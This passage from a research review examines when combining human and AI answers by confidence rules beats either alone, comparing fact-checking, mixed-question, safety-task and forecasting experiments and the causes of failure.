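| Person who is right 70% of the time | 0.3 | 81% |
| Person who is right 70% of the time | 0.62 | 80% |
| Second AI that is right 80% of the time | 0.6 | 83% |

The person adds nothing when the correlation between their errors and the first AI's equals d₂/d₁, which is 0.62 here. This person is a better partner than the second AI only if that correlation is below about 0.13. For a person who is right 78% of the time, it would only need to be below about 0.48.

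The meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, real teams fell short of complementarity. According to Jain and colleagues, it also shows that people find it harder to add value when the AI is more accurate than they are, and that gains are more likely when the AI does only part of the task.

### A gain on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues achieved complementarity with an AI that was more accurate than people. The AI was right on 87.7% of their 1,918 sentences, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. An average of five or six people rated each sentence, and their most common verdict was right 80.6% of the time.

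The rule used the AI's verdict if the AI's confidence was above 62%, and the raters' most common verdict otherwise. The raters' vote decided 280 sentences and was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3% (p = 0.012), a gain of about 30 sentences. In a later round, individual raters averaged 69.3% on the same 280 sentences, so using a single fact-checker instead of the vote would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.3 points.

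The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. The same cut-off worked again with new ratings from more practised people, giving 90.3%, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same as before.

Jain and colleagues say they succeeded because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. But a rule with a single cut-off can work without calibration, as long as people do better than the AI on the sentences where the AI's confidence is low.

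### Little gain on a wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested similar rules on questions from nine sources, involving web searches, long stories, graduate-level science, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They left one source out of the routing tests because their AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to recalibrate both confidences by isotonic regression and to set cut-offs, then tested the rules on the other 952.

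On these 952 questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for combining the two reached 69.3%, which is four more correct answers than the AI alone. Three of the four were on web-search questions and one was on a science question. The researchers estimated that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small, so the true gain could easily be zero.

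The researchers name three limits on combining the answers. The AI was 19 points more accurate than people, so overruling it was usually a mistake. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect selection between their answers would have reached only about 78% accuracy. Confidence also couldn't reliably identify those questions. On 306 conversations that tested whether people and AI could spot deception, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, however the researchers measured or recalibrated it. In one of the three sets of conversations, people and the AI disagreed 60% of the time, so a confidence signal that worked could have helped a great deal.

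The contrast with the fact-checking experiment is clearest where the AI was least confident. On 122 such questions, people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's 37.7%. Most of these questions were hard for both, so giving them to people would have gained little.

### A large opportunity that rules mostly missed

Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes, which leaves more room for improvement. Their 3,957 items included judging whether a household robot should refuse a task and whether an assistant's message was deceptive. The 416 raters worked with or without AI help, and the researchers used the most common answer from three people for each item.

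Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People's errors overlapped less with the AI's than two AI models' errors did with each other. The correlation in correctness was about 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

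The researchers then tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method and human-AI pairing. For each, they reported whichever rule did best on the test items, which favours the rules. Even so, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

This comparison uses whichever source was better on each dataset, which a team might not know in advance. Over all 3,163 test items, following the more confident side gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This gain is small but statistically significant, and it came mainly from questions about different cultures and from web searches, where accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.8%. Gemini alone was already right on 89.2% of the web searches, and the same rule improved that by only 0.4 percentage points.

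On the robot tasks, the rule did slightly better than Sonnet (79.3% against 78.3%) but much worse than people alone (84.7%). Sonnet accepted 39 unsafe tasks in all five of its runs that people correctly refused. Its confidence, measured by agreement between runs, was therefore 100% on these tasks, and the rule kept its wrong answers. Other rules hardly used the human answers. One that the researchers fitted to past data chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 items on which only people were right.

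The researchers also tried choosing between human and AI answers by the question's content instead of by confidence. They gave a language model a list of the kinds of question that had favoured people in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and asked it to decide who should answer each question. Its choices were on average about 1 point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

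### Help that removes useful disagreement

A rule for combining human and AI answers can use only the corrections that people make, and AI help can lead people to make fewer. Some of Shi and colleagues' raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, in random order and with a reason for each. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters with this help were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters without it. On items that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters with the help were less useful as a check on the AI. The records don't show whether the researchers assigned raters to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

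Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time.

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict, reasoning or confidence. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure.

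| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The evidence did not lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, though the small rise could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

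When the rule used the majority verdict of raters who had seen only the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. A team should keep testing whether the help it gives fact-checkers still works as they gain experience.

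### Errors that people and AI share

Choosing a good rule is harder when nobody knows how accurate the AI is on a new task. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines when a person estimating a quantity can be sure that using the AI's estimate will reduce their expected squared error. In the paper's basic model, where errors follow a normal distribution, the condition is

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise)

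Here γ is the highest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in the person's estimates and δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.1. The limit on γ is stricter for a more accurate person, whose estimates contain less noise. If the errors are independent or tend to go in opposite directions, any δ above zero is enough.

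Without this uncertainty, the person could benefit from any useful information the AI adds to their own. The condition is therefore needed because there is no joint record. Meeting it guarantees only an improvement on the person alone, not complementarity.

On a set of 7,383 human forecasts, the errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96. The best recalibration of the human forecasts alone reduced their mean squared error from 0.514 to 0.154. Adding the AI's forecasts left it at 0.154 because both made nearly the same errors. For predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and adding the AI's predictions reduced the error by about 3%.

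### Merging lists of possible answers

For questions with many possible answers, a rule can combine candidate answers instead of choosing between two final ones. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person lists the answers they consider plausible. The AI then removes listed answers whose probability is below one cut-off and adds unlisted ones whose probability is above another. For example, a fact-checker who thinks an event happened in 1962 or 1963 might get back 1963 and 1964.

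The researchers set both cut-offs using past cases. They chose the removal cut-off from cases where the person's list contained the right answer, so that the AI rarely removes it. They chose the addition cut-off from cases where the list lacked the right answer, so that the AI usually adds it. They prove that both error rates stay within chosen limits if new cases resemble the past ones. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are miscalibrated, though the lists then get longer.

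In tests on images, medical diagnoses and numerical estimates, the merged lists were shorter than the person's or the AI's own lists, contained the right answer more often, or both. An editor who needs one verdict may still have to choose from the list, and a list with both answers is useless for a true-or-false claim.

### Three possible causes of failure

Combining answers by confidence can fail because the confidence is poorly calibrated, because it separates correct answers from wrong ones poorly, or because the human adds something in too few cases. The table compares the three main experiments, using the test items for the second and third.

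| | Fact-checking | Mixed questions | Safety-related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 67.0% |
| People's most common answer | 80.6% | 49.9% | 64.6% |
| Combined by a rule | 89.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
| Perfect selection | not reported | about 78% | 79.1% |

Poor calibration does not explain most of the missing gain. On the mixed questions, Xu and colleagues reduced the AI's ECE from 0.18 to 0.08 and people's from 0.16 to 0.04. They also set separate cut-offs for different kinds of task, which helps when an AI is overconfident on one kind but not another. The rules still gained only 0.4 points.

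Calibration was a bigger problem on the safety-related tasks. Shi and colleagues fitted their corrections to several datasets together, which lowered the AI models' ECE over all the datasets combined to between 0.04 and 0.09. Within single datasets, ECE remained between 0.14 and 0.18, though the smaller samples probably explain part of that.

This probably explains why the rule did worse than people on the robot tasks. If confidence had been calibrated for those tasks alone, it would have averaged about 85% for people and 78% for Sonnet. A rule using only these averages would have followed people every time and matched their accuracy. Better calibration within each dataset could therefore have prevented some of the cases where the rule did worse than the better source, but it couldn't by itself have identified which of that source's answers were wrong.

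A shortage of useful human answers was not the main problem in these two experiments either. On the safety-related tasks, perfect selection would have added about 12 points to Sonnet's accuracy, while the rule added 0.9. On the mixed questions, perfect selection would have added 8.9 points, and the rule added 0.4. Perfect selection is an unrealistic standard because it requires knowing which answer is right. In the earlier example of two calibrated and independent teammates who each get 70 claims in 100 right, following the more confident one gives 76, while perfect selection gives 91. That is only 29% of the possible gain, even in a favourable case, but the rules in the two experiments captured just 7% and about 4%. The shortage was decisive only for the forecasts in which people and AI made nearly identical errors.

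The data best support poor discrimination as the main cause. On the safety-related tasks, the AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. On the deception conversations among the mixed questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Even a reliable sign that the AI is probably wrong isn't enough reason to defer to a person, because the person may be even more likely to be wrong. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers to a question about cultures agreed, and a person disagreed with Sonnet, the person was right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On reasoning puzzles with the same level of doubt, the person was right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times.

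Better confidence signals may be possible. In a separate test with the model Qwen3.5-9B, Shi and colleagues predicted whether an answer was right from whether the model's other four answers to the same question were right. This method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for the best confidence measure they trained and 0.70 for agreement between runs. A team can't use it on new claims, because it requires knowing the correct answer, but the result shows that the model's mistakes follow a pattern.
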